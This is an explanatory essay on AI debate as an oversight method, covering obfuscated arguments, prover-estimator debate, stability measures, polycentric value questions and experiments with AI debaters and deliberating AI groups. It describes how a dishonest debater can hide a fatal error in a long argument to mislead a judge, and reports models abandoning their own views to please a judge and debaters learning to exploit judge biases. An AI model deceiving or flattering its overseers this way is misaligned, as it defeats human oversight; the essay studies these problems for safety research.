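Irving and colleagues compared debate with the problem classes of complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they need. They replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can answer only fairly easy questions. If Alice may show it a solution, it can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If Bob may reply, it can settle whether any plan is better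 than Alice's, because Bob will name one if it exists.

When the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. It includes deciding who would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both sides played perfectly.

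One example is counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499. She has to state how many are below 500,000 and how many are above it, and the two figures have to add up to her total, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, Alice splits that range the same way, and they repeat this until, after about 20 splits, they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. For numbers up to 300 digits long, nobody could count the primes one by one, but the debate would need only about 1,000 splits.

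As in the holiday example, the debaters follow only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, and the judge may not need to read the whole path. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and the other, Bob, points to one step that doesn't follow. For a calculation with about a million simple logical steps, the judge reads 23 bits (zeros or ones), of which 20 give the position of the step and three give its result and its two inputs.

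These results mean that the number of possible packages alone need not prevent a debate from working, although Irving and colleagues did not apply them to Fuller's museums. Suppose two museums are dividing 20 paintings, each may take any number, and the goal is the highest total score. There are 1,048,576 possible divisions. Alice names one, Bob names a better one if it exists, and the judge compares the two totals. The judge therefore sees only two complete divisions, whereas Fuller expected a court to need an almost endless series of them.

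This works only if Bob can find the better division. The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, so Bob can always find it.

### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters are more limited. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments at OpenAI in 2019 in which people debated physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, before a judge who found the subject confusing. The dishonest debaters often dodged questions, so the researchers made the two sides pick one disputed claim in each round and argue only about that.

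This left the dishonest debaters another way to win. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported the obfuscated arguments problem, in which dishonest debaters could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false, and therefore that some step was wrong, but could not say which.

For example, a computer can quickly establish that a number hundreds of digits long is not prime, but it may be unable to find the number's factors. Suppose Alice falsely claims that such a number is prime. She can divide the possible factors into ten ranges and say that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these ten subclaims is false, but he can't tell which without making progress on finding a factor. He picks a range at random, Alice divides it into ten smaller ones, and they repeat this. The debate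 almost certainly ends on a range that contains no factor, so the judge rules for Alice.

Barnes and Christiano also gave a recipe that works for false claims in general. In a slightly simplified form, Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement B that neither side knows to be true or false, and offers two subclaims:

- If B, then F.
- If "if B, then F" is true, then F.

Together these imply F. In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So exactly one subclaim is false, the first if B is true or the second if B is false, and Bob can't tell which. Alice can split each subclaim the same way, using a new unknown statement. After ten rounds, only one of the 1,024 small claims is false.

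An honest argument with 1,024 steps would look much the same to the judge as a dishonest one. In both cases, Alice says every step is sound, Bob says there is a mistake but he doesn't know where, and any step the judge checks will almost certainly be correct. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people should trust only arguments short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless they contain many flaws. They doubted that such arguments could justify many important decisions.

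Alice could avoid the problem by writing out her whole argument in steps that a person can judge, so that Bob could read it and point to the bad one. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written argument may be far too long. Suppose an AI system reaches an answer in 1,000 steps, using shortcuts it learned in training, and each step would take another 1,000 steps to justify to a person. The full argument would then have a million steps. If Alice writes out the 1,000 steps and expands only the one that Bob challenges, she writes about 2,000. But Bob has to choose a step before he sees its details, which allows Alice to hide an error from him and even from herself.

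### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which Bob no longer has to find the false subclaim. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the subclaim she picked until they reach a question that a person can judge directly. Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob's probability was, but only if she was right about the direction.

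Hiding an error no longer helps Alice much if she can't find it either. Suppose she offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides an error the same way in the next round, his estimate there will usually be off by about one point.

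Bob also has to say how the subclaims depend on one another. Barnes and Christiano had already met this problem when an honest debater knew that two claims could not both be true but did not know which was false. Giving each a 50 percent chance would suggest a 25 percent chance that both were true, when the right figure was zero. They let a debater say how likely one claim was if the other was true. In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, so the method is practical only if Alice uses a few subclaims at a time.

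The new rules create a difficulty for an honest Alice. Suppose all ten of her subclaims are true and her conclusion depends on all ten. A dishonest Bob can insist that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His probability for any subclaim Alice picks is off by only 10 percentage points, but together his probabilities imply that her conclusion is certainly false. An honest Bob faced with an obfuscated argument would give the same probabilities, so the payments can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

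Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore required decompositions to be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims don't make the conclusion wrong. They measured stability with a number, ρ (rho). A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, even if the errors are linked. In the example above, a 10 percent chance of error in each of ten subclaims can make the conclusion certain to be wrong, so ρ is 10.

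They proved that an honest Alice can win if she can find a stable decomposition and knows the answers to its subclaims. A dishonest Alice does worse on average than an honest one even if she uses an unstable decomposition, so the protocol errs toward rejecting such arguments. (An early version of the paper contained an error in the main theorem, which came from the way it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined the project, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error and corrected it.)

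This restriction matters more in some subjects than in others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect conclusions drawn from many uncertain studies to be stable, but a single wrong line can make a mathematical proof fail. They suggest that debaters could have a computer check the mathematical parts and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

The guarantee also covers only Alice's average reward over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular question wrong. Another technical weakness is that Bob's best strategy depends on how Alice plays.

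### Catching an error without knowing where it is

Li and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, later published a simpler protocol. It works for the same stable problems, but its guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a simple rule for combining subclaims, a limit on ρ and a number of rounds, d. The debate then goes as follows:

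1. Alice answers the question, breaks her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. Under the agreed rule, these answers have to support her claim, or she loses.
2. Bob works out how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If ρ is above the limit, Alice loses.
3. If ρ is within the limit, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities that depend on how the subclaims combine.
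4. Alice has to defend her answer to that subclaim in the next round.
5. After d rounds, a person judges the one claim that remains. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

Bob only has to understand the structure of the argument. He does not have to know whether any subclaims are false, or which ones.

In an example from Li and colleagues, everyone agrees to accept a statistical assumption in a research project if at least 50 of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 papers meet both conditions. If the assumption lacks a majority, at most 49 papers do, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 must be wrong or fail to support it. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26 percent, of catching a false subclaim.

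If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, one bad paper among those 50 overturns her conclusion. Checking one of the 50 at random might have only a 2 percent chance of finding it. Li and colleagues let Bob reject her argument for this reason. They thought people should be suspicious of an argument that fails if any piece of evidence is wrong, when each piece rests on a fuzzy human judgment.

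### Fractional block sensitivity

For other ways of combining subclaims, Bob needs a general method for working out ρ and choosing what to check. Li and colleagues used fractional block sensitivity, which measures how easily a few hidden errors in the subclaims can overturn the conclusion. The measure comes from the study of how much of an input an algorithm has to read. They also call it ρ because it is equivalent to stability.

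A "sensitive block" is a set of subclaims such that reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. In the example with 66 supporting papers, any 17 of those papers form a sensitive block. Each sensitive block B gets a weight, w(B), and ρ is the largest total weight that the following rules allow:

- Maximize the sum of w(B) over all sensitive blocks B.
- No weight may be negative.
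- For each subclaim, the weights of all the blocks that contain it may add up to at most 1.

This is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers can solve. *All Classical Adversary Methods are Equivalent for Total Functions* (2017) uses the same definition. The last rule limits how much any one subclaim can contribute, so a high ρ means that the conclusion can be overturned in many ways that don't rely heavily on the same few subclaims.

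"Fractional" refers to the weights. *Exact Quantum Algorithms for Composed Boolean Functions* (2026) contrasts this measure with ordinary block sensitivity, which is the largest number of sensitive blocks that fit without overlapping. Only three separate blocks of 17 papers fit into 66, leaving 15 unused. Fractional weights let the blocks overlap and use all 66 papers, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

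| Alice's claim | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a false subclaim if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support her | 17 | About 4 | At least 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers support her | 1 | 50 | At least 2% |
| All of n steps are correct | 1 | n | At least 1 in n |

Bob gets his probabilities by solving a companion problem, called the dual. He gives each subclaim a score of zero or more, choosing the scores so that they add up to at least 1 in every sensitive block and their overall total is as small as possible. By a standard theorem, this smallest total equals ρ, so Bob divides each score by ρ to get the probability of picking that subclaim. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a score of 1/17, so he is equally likely to pick any of them.

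This works because if Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would reverse it. Her wrong answers therefore form a sensitive block, and their scores add up to at least 1. This means Bob picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ, wherever Alice has placed her errors.

Alice then has to defend a false subclaim, and the same reasoning applies in the next round. If ρ is the agreed limit, Bob catches a false claim after d rounds with probability at least (1/ρ)^d. With ρ at 4 and three rounds, this is 1 in 64. If the debaters ran the protocol about 190 times, Bob would have a 95 percent chance of catching the false claim at least once.

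That is still far less work than checking everything. If every claim splits into 99 subclaims, three rounds of splitting produce 99³ = 970,299 final claims, compared with 4³ = 64. But if ρ were 50 at every level, the 64 would rise to 50³ = 125,000. Raising the agreed limit on ρ therefore allows more delicate arguments but can require more work.

Irving and colleagues had been unsure whether challenging one item was enough when considerations don't simply add up. ρ resolves this for any agreed rule that combines yes-or-no subclaims. It also covers linked errors, since Bob's chance of catching Alice is the same whether or not her wrong answers share a cause. But ρ doesn't protect against a wrong rule. If ten papers rest on the same mistaken assumption and the judge of a final claim doesn't notice it, counting the papers still gives the wrong answer.

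### The limit on any protocol of this kind

Li and colleagues proved that no other protocol can do much better under their assumptions. The judge can see the whole tree of subclaims and has help from an honest Bob, but both can use human judgment only as a black box, which they can question but not examine. If ρ is at least 4 in every step, being right 90 percent of the time after three levels takes at least 52 questions. In general, the number of questions has to grow in proportion to ρ^d, where d is the number of levels.

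The proof works because, however Bob and the judge spread their questions over the final claims, some sensitive block gets only a small share of them. If human judgment gave the opposite answers in that block, the conclusion would change, but anyone who asked no questions there would see exactly the same evidence.

The limit counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's, so it doesn't contradict the PSPACE result. In that result, Bob has enough computing power to know where the flaw is before the judge asks anything.

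The proof also assumes that the final questions are all distinct. Suppose Alice's claim needs 100 subclaims, and all 100 depend only on whether the passport office takes two weeks. A person can settle all of them with one answer. When the parts of a question depend on each other, they may often share facts in this way, so checking them could take fewer than ρ^d questions. Someone would have to work out how often this happens for each kind of problem.

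A protocol could also escape the limit by using more than the answers to questions. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) designed methods that need only one AI system to prove its answer. According to Li and colleagues, these methods work when the calculation tolerates a small fraction of wrong answers, or when the answers follow a simple algebraic pattern that lets the judge test them in new ways. Li and colleagues doubt that human judgment has such a pattern, because using it would be like reading the code that produces a person's opinions.

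These debate theorems all describe games in which good strategies exist, but AI systems still have to learn those strategies. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know in advance how the judge decides. The paper shows cases in which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. It also shows cases in which each wrong verdict leads to many wrong answers, so a judge who is usually right may still train a system that is often wrong.

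### Interaction and sensitivity

Stability resembles the opposite of polycentricity, since a small change can upset the whole of either a polycentric problem or an unstable argument. This comparison is an inference from the definitions used by Brown-Cohen and colleagues and Li and colleagues, who do not make it themselves. Under those definitions, interaction and sensitivity are different properties, and a question can have either without the other.

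When a candidate wins an election with 2,000,001 ballots by a single vote, one misread ballot can change the winner, even though the ballots do not interact. Here ρ is 1,000,001. A court can easily settle this kind of question by ordering a recount, but Bob's random checks have almost no chance of catching a single misread ballot.

The museums provide the opposite case. In the example with four paintings, deciding each one separately gave each museum 16 points, while another division gave M 26 and G 20. Suppose Alice claims that the second division is better for both museums. Her claim breaks into two subclaims, one for each museum, so ρ is only 2. If her claim is false, Bob has at least an even chance of picking a false subclaim. The paintings still interact strongly, since M's 26 points include a bonus of 8 for having R and C together, but that interaction stays inside a single subclaim.

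Suppose Alice instead claims that each painting is rightly placed, and offers one subclaim per painting. Li and colleagues assume that every subclaim has a fixed answer, but these subclaims don't have one until the other paintings are settled, so ρ is undefined. Fuller's lawyer does not know what to prove about the Cézanne for the same reason.

Alice could try to fix the answers by rewording the subclaims. She might say that each painting has gone to the museum that values it more on its own. All four subclaims are then true of the poor division, and ρ is only 4. But they don't show that the division is good. If the judge accepts them as proof that it is, Bob loses, because he has no false subclaim to attack.

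In Barnes and colleagues' physics debates, dishonest debaters often divided a problem in a misleading way and then made only true statements about the parts. Barnes and Christiano later addressed this with rules that let the honest debater challenge the link between the subclaims and the conclusion. Li and colleagues likewise require that correct answers to the subclaims always produce the correct conclusion, and they rely on people to recognize whether a proposed decomposition meets this requirement. How well debate handles polycentric questions may depend heavily on whether people can recognize this.

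Alice might instead say that each painting is in the right place given where the other three are. These subclaims also have fixed answers, but they are all true whether M or G has R and C. Those two divisions have total scores of 46 and 45, so the subclaims can't establish which total is higher. They show only that moving any one painting would lower the total.

She can always compare complete packages, but this may take a great many subclaims. Suppose again that there are 20 paintings, that each museum may take any number, and that Alice claims to have found the division with the highest total score. How many subclaims she needs depends on how the paintings interact:

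| Interaction among the 20 paintings | What Alice has to show | Subclaims |
|---|---|---|
| None | Each painting is with the museum that values it more | 20 |
| Only within five separate groups of four | In each group, her division beats the other 15 | 75 |
| Among all 20 | Her division beats every other division | 1,048,575 |

Her conclusion needs every subclaim in each case, so ρ equals the number of subclaims. Interaction makes the claim more sensitive here because it rules out the shorter decompositions. The groups of four show why Simon's nearly decomposable systems would suit debate, at least when the links between groups are too weak to change any answer.

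Random checks would be useless against a million subclaims, but Bob doesn't need them if he can find a better division himself. Whether he can depends partly on how the paintings interact. If he tries to improve Alice's division by moving one painting at a time, he may get stuck at the same peak as she did. Unlike in the prime number example, where Bob knows that Alice is wrong, he may then honestly believe that her division is the best, and the judge will hear no objection.

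Interaction also affects how far debaters can narrow their dispute. If a museum's 20 paintings affect one another's value only in pairs, the collection's total value is the sum of 20 separate values and 190 pair bonuses, and the debaters can narrow their dispute to one of those 210 figures. If each painting's value depends on the entire collection, there may be no such list. Without one, a person has to compare two whole collections at the end of the debate, which is the kind of judgment the debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

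## Which questions of value are polycentric, and what experiments show

Questions of value ask what is good, fair or right. Some can be argued one point at a time, but others would go wrong if argued that way, as would the dispute over the museums' paintings. The difference has little to do with the subject, since a single school can face both kinds.

### Four value questions at one school

Fuller described reasoning from shared purposes as a third area of rational argument, besides arguments about facts and arguments about what follows logically from accepted statements. For example, people might agree that a school library exists to get children reading, and disagree only about whether that purpose requires it to stop fining them for late books. He thought adjudication could handle such disputes, even without a rule to apply, because each side can appeal to a purpose that the other accepts.

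One debater might say that library fines keep poorer children away, and the other that popular books won't come back without them. A judge could settle much of this by finding out what happened at libraries that dropped their fines. The question gets harder if the library turns out to have two purposes, such as attracting children who never read and supplying those who read constantly, because it then has to weigh one against the other.

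Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, give a school example of this kind of weighing. A school can raise its average results by teaching pupils in separate ability groups from age 11, but this will widen the gap between the top and bottom groups. No fact establishes how large a gain in achievement would justify a given increase in inequality. But the school has only one choice to make, so by the earlier test the question is not polycentric. Two debaters might never agree, but they would still be arguing about the same question. It would become polycentric if the school also had to decide how easily pupils could change groups, and if the best answer to each question depended on the other.

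Dividing benefits among many people is often polycentric. Suppose a school has to split 60 children into two classes. Friends want to stay together, a few children fight, and each class should have its share of pupils who need extra help. Whether Maya belongs in the first class depends on where several other children go, and their placement depends partly on hers.

Scarcity alone creates a milder problem. If 30 families apply for ten bursaries, the school can score each family's need separately and help the ten with the highest scores. Giving one family a bursary still leaves one fewer for the others, but the claims affect each other only through the cutoff. Separate scoring stops working if a family's need depends on who else gets a bursary, as it might when two cousins share a home.

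Finally, the school may have to set a standard for cases that haven't happened yet. Suppose it wants a rule on extra time in exams for anxious pupils. It can allow 10 minutes or 30, and it can take a pupil's word or ask for a doctor's note. A note is probably worth requiring for 30 minutes but not for 10, because the longer allowance would tempt more pupils to exaggerate. The right amount of time also depends on whether the school requires a note. If it takes pupils at their word, 10 minutes is safer, but if it asks for a note, it can be more generous. The school therefore has to compare complete rules. Two debaters could compare the four possible rules here, but a full code of conduct would have far too many.

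### Moore, Dancy and Kagan on adding up reasons

Even when there is only one choice to make, the reasons for and against it may interact. The philosopher G. E. Moore described a version of this in *Principia Ethica* (1903), where he argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities. He thought that a beautiful object nobody sees and bare consciousness each have little value, but that the enjoyment of beauty is one of the best things there is.

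Moore also thought that two evils could together be less bad than one of them alone. Wickedness and pain are both bad, but wickedness that is painfully punished may be better, on the whole, than wickedness that goes unpunished. The formula for interaction between two choices works here too. With invented scores of −10 for unpunished wickedness, −4 for the pain alone, −8 for the two together and 0 for neither, the interaction is −8 + 0 + 10 + 4 = 6. This is the difference between −8 and the −14 you would get by adding the two evils.

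For Moore, each part keeps its own value wherever it appears, and the difference belongs to the whole. Jonathan Dancy went further in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). According to his holism of reasons, a fact that favors an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even against the act. If Ann borrows a book from Ben, she normally has a reason to give it back to him. But if she learns that Ben stole it from a library, Dancy would say that she has no reason at all to return it to him, rather than a reason that the theft outweighs.

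Shelly Kagan applied a similar thought to a common method of moral argument in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988). The method compares two cases that are alike in every way but one. In a famous pair from the philosopher James Rachels, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones means to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Jones seems as bad as Smith. Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. Spelled out, the argument runs:

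1. The two cases differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
2. Smith and Jones act equally badly.
3. So the difference between killing and letting die does not matter here.
4. So it does not matter anywhere.

People also use this method to argue the opposite. They find a pair of cases in which killing does seem worse and conclude that it is always worse by about that much.

The last step needs the assumption that a factor makes the same difference wherever it appears. Kagan thought people accept this because they picture an act's moral status as a sum, to which each factor adds or subtracts its own amount. But factors could combine in other ways. Suppose the badness of an act were the harm it does multiplied by the agent's responsibility. Someone who compared only harmless acts would find that responsibility made no difference, because the product would always be zero, and might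 wrongly conclude that it never matters. Self-defense may work like this. If a man is trying to murder someone, it may make no moral difference whether his intended victim pushes him into a pit or fails to warn him about it, but it could matter a great deal if he were an innocent passerby.

Kagan argued that people who rely on matched cases need some reason to think moral factors add together, and usually don't give one. He did not claim to know how the factors combine.

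### Why this matters to debaters

Debaters need arguments that a judge can settle one piece at a time, so matched cases are very useful to them. Suppose Alice, defending ability groups, points out that nobody objects when a school offers extra mathematics to keen pupils, although this also widens the gap between pupils. She concludes that a wider gap can't matter much. The judge can easily agree about the extra mathematics, but Alice's conclusion assumes that a wider gap matters as little when the school sorts pupils at age 11 as it does when pupils volunteer.

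The protocol of Li and colleagues doesn't require reasons to combine by addition, and it would also work with a rule that lets one reason cancel another. But people may not know how moral reasons combine, and if Kagan is right, they may assume the wrong rule. Alice could then offer several true subclaims that don't support her conclusion, and Bob would have no false subclaim to attack, as in the example where each painting went to the museum that valued it more.

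Bob could still attack the rule by describing a school where the gap widened because of sorting and asking whether the judge still thinks it unimportant. Debaters should be good at finding counterexamples, and the judge can consider each one as a whole case without a theory of how the reasons combine. But a counterexample shows only that Alice's rule is wrong and doesn't supply a better one.

### The case for reasons that keep their weight

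Some philosophers think that at least the basic reasons are more consistent across cases than Dancy allowed. W. D. Ross held in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that keeping a promise always counts in an act's favor, even when something else matters more. Roger Crisp has argued that the reason given in examples like the borrowed book is a surface reason rather than an ultimate one. On this view, Ann's ultimate reason had more to do with respecting what belongs to people than with simply having got the book from Ben, and it now favors returning the book to the library.

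Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, in *Principled Ethics* (2006), accept for the sake of argument that reasons change with context but deny that this rules out principles. A principle can include the conditions, such as that borrowing a book gives someone a reason to return it to the lender unless the lender stole it. Dancy allowed that a few reasons might never vary, but denied that they had to be invariant to be reasons.

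Utilitarians, who think the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, have the simplest reply. They usually hold that a given amount of suffering counts the same whoever suffers it and whatever else happens, and that total well-being is a sum.

These replies would make moral subclaims easier to debate. If the full statement of a reason has a fixed weight, Alice can put the conditions into the subclaim, much as she could put paintings R and C into a single subclaim about one museum's score. But a careful statement of when inequality between pupils matters might need a dozen exceptions, and a judge would have to know whether the list was complete. Ross's view also leaves a problem, because a reason that always points the same way can still vary in strength, and a close decision depends on that strength.

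Even if reasons had fixed weights, some value questions would still not be safe to split up. A utilitarian dividing 60 children into two classes adds each child's happiness to the total by a fixed rule, but can't place Maya without considering her friends, because each placement changes other children's happiness. Polycentricity in Fuller's sense comes from this kind of interaction between choices, while holism comes from interaction between reasons. The ability-group question can involve holism alone, and the utilitarian's class list involves only polycentricity. Questions such as how to reform a health service probably involve both.

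### Two-sided debates about moral dilemmas

The philosophical arguments are a guide to where AI debate might have trouble, but not to how often it does. Most experiments can't show how often either, because they use questions with known answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with two-sided debate on questions without known answers.

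The researchers began with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas but also some questions of opinion, such as whether advanced AI threatens humanity. One dilemma was whether a doctor should perform a life-saving operation that the patient's insurance won't cover, and personally pay for the supplies. The researchers asked four AI models each question repeatedly, in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which rewording changed no model's answer. Each pair of models then debated each question. Each side had three turns of up to about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decided which side was right. The debaters included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which are now well behind the best systems.

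In some debates, the researchers let a debater choose its side after reading a description of a judge who seemed likely to disagree with it. For instance, a model that put duty ahead of revenge might face a judge described as vindictive. All four models abandoned their own view much more often than when they had no description of the judge. This is hardly surprising, because their instructions made winning the main objective, but debate training also rewards winning. Researchers can at least check whether a debater that learns to please the judge still gets a mathematics problem right, but they have no such check on a moral dilemma.

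When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker also had an advantage, winning significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings. The second speaker can answer the first and has the last word. This is easy to fix by having both debaters write each turn without seeing what the other is writing. Carro and colleagues also ran debates this way, and swapped the order in which the judge read the two sides.

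In both formats, debaters were more persuasive when they argued for their own view. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may have favored those views because it already shared them. The four debaters tended to put the same moral norms first, and the judge was a similar kind of model. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the researchers did not measure the judge's opinions beforehand. When another model compared individual arguments, however, it rated those that went against a debater's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

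The judge also tended to pick the same side of a question, whoever argued for it. Each question had 12 debates in which the sides spoke in turn, and the judge's more frequent verdict accounted for 85.9 percent of its decisions on average. A judge who tossed a coin would score about 61 percent on this measure. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs probably mattered a great deal. That is plausible, but some of the questions, such as whether a judge should take a bribe to free a guilty defendant, were so easy that a good debate judge would give the same answer every time.

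Each question in the experiment asked for a single choice between two answers, so the results bear on weighing values, not on dividing benefits or designing a rule. The researchers had also removed more than half of their questions for inconsistency, and these may well have included many of the most closely balanced moral questions.

### A more encouraging result, about facts

A later experiment by much the same team had more encouraging results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people, selected so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Among those who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share with the right answer rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Hearing a single AI adviser argue for one answer did not help, and accuracy in that group went from 51.3 to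 48.8 percent.

AI judges did less well. When the researchers gave them no false beliefs to start with, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79 percent, though the drop could have been due to chance.

All the questions were factual, however. They covered ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Someone who thinks that no supersonic airliner ever carried passengers is mistaken, and a debater can supply the facts. Someone who cares more about equality between pupils than about average results hasn't made a mistake of that kind. The gain among human judges is good evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but it can't be carried over to moral dilemmas without a further argument. (To assume that it carries over would be rather like the step Kagan criticized.)

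In one part of the experiment, some participants read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. For example, a debate about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s might lead to a question about an accident in 2000. These participants were right 58.4 percent of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. Even a clearer result would have concerned one belief supporting another. The facts about the accident don't depend on what anyone decides about American policy, whereas the right place for a painting changes when another painting moves.

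Small groups of human judges, deciding by majority vote, were right 62.5 percent of the time after reading the debates, up from 43.1 percent before. Discussion among the judges did not improve their individual accuracy, which was 63.0 percent just before it and 62.2 percent afterward. On questions of value, where there is no accuracy to measure, researchers have mostly studied discussion.

### AI groups that discuss value questions without a judge

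Two studies from 2026 look at AI systems that discuss contested questions together. The systems don't argue for assigned sides and no judge picks a winner, so neither study tests AI debate. Both are still relevant to it, because two debaters are often copies of one model and may overlook the same objections.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compared groups of five AI agents with citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public meet to discuss a policy. The study comprised 1,980 runs, using 12 topics that real assemblies had considered and 11 arrangements of leading models from late 2025. A third of the runs were controls, in which the agents filled in a survey twice without discussion.

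The main measure is a consistency index from political science. Each participant rates a list of considerations and ranks some policies. The index is based on the gap, for each pair of participants, between how closely they agree about the considerations and how closely they agree about the policies. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.6 but their rankings at only 0.2, the gap is 0.4. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap, so an average gap of 0.4 gives a score of 0.2. People can disagree strongly and still score well, as long as those who share reasons also share conclusions.

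Discussion raised the index by 0.099 in the human assemblies and by 0.029 among AI agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate. This means the average gap shrank by about 0.05 for people and 0.015 for AI agents. Both estimates of the rise in the index are rough, and their 95 percent intervals overlap, running from 0.026 to 0.196 for people and from −0.004 to 0.076 for the AI groups.

The AI groups did best on a question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, where the index rose by about 0.24. The index fell on Swiss health care reform and on begging policy in Uppsala, Sweden. Flechtner concludes that AI discussion works better on practical local questions than on ethically contested ones. With only 12 topics, this pattern is tentative, and it provides little evidence about polycentricity. Fuller used bridge design as an example of a problem whose parts all depend on each other,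 and health care reform also has many interacting parts. The two topics differ in how much people disagree about values, and in many other ways.

The AI agents in the study also agreed too much to begin with, with survey answers about a third as spread out as people's. In a small follow-up of 60 discussions, the agents received different outlooks based on real participants' answers. They then started further apart than people do, but the index did not improve. An observer might not have noticed anything wrong, because the AI groups scored about as well as people on an automated measure of respectful, well-justified discussion (2.94 and 2.98 on a scale from 0 to 4). A judge who relied on the manner of an argument would have the same difficulty noticing a problem.

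Batra and colleagues had three copies of a small model read each other's answers and then revise their own. For comparison, the same copies reconsidered their answers the same number of times without seeing the others'. The 2,400 questions included 220 moral trade-offs, like the one about ability groups. The researchers had an AI model write these trade-offs so that both answers would be defensible.

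On these trade-offs, which have two defensible answers, copies of Qwen3.5-9B that read each other's answers reached unanimous agreement 37 percentage points more often than copies that thought alone. On clear moral questions, such as whether to hand in a classmate's essay as one's own, reading each other's answers made almost no difference because the copies already agreed. Discussion therefore produced the most new agreement on the trade-offs, where agreement is the weakest evidence.

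On value questions, about 70 percent of the other copies' influence on Qwen came from their reasoning and the rest from their bare answers, so the copies were not just following the majority. But when a copy changed its answer on a moral trade-off, the researchers could usually predict the new answer before the copy had written any reasons of its own. The explanation that followed may have been largely a justification for an answer that was already determined.

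On questions with known answers, groups that communicated were unanimously wrong after three rounds more often than groups that didn't, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points depending on the model. Batra and colleagues also estimated how many independent opinions the three copies were worth, using the formula 3 / (1 + 2r), where r is the correlation between one copy being right and another being right. If the copies are always right or wrong together, r is 1 and they are worth one opinion. After 12 rounds on questions where they had first disagreed, copies that communicated were worth 1.02 to 1.07 opinions, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that didn't. The models were small, so larger ones may behave differently.

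None of these four experiments isolates polycentricity. To do that, researchers would have to keep the subject and the values fixed and change only how strongly the choices interact. They could, for instance, ask debaters to divide the same four paintings with a bonus of 0, half a point or 8 points for keeping a pair together, and measure how often the judge reaches a good division. The scores would determine a right answer, which moral dilemmas lack. A second version could test whether it helps to allow debaters to propose only complete divisions.

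### A safety case that leaves values out

The best-developed plan for relying on debate avoids the problem by excluding questions that involve "(some notion of) value judgements." *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system trained by debate is safe. The system would do research inside an AI company, on conceptual and empirical questions about AI development.

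Buhl and colleagues say they kept the domain narrow because they expected people to have less systematic bias on the questions that remain. Random mistakes by judges should cancel out over a long training run, but a mistake that most people make in the same direction won't, and a debater can learn to exploit it. They thought moral and emotional bias would be less common in AI research, though they still expected judges to make errors of reasoning.

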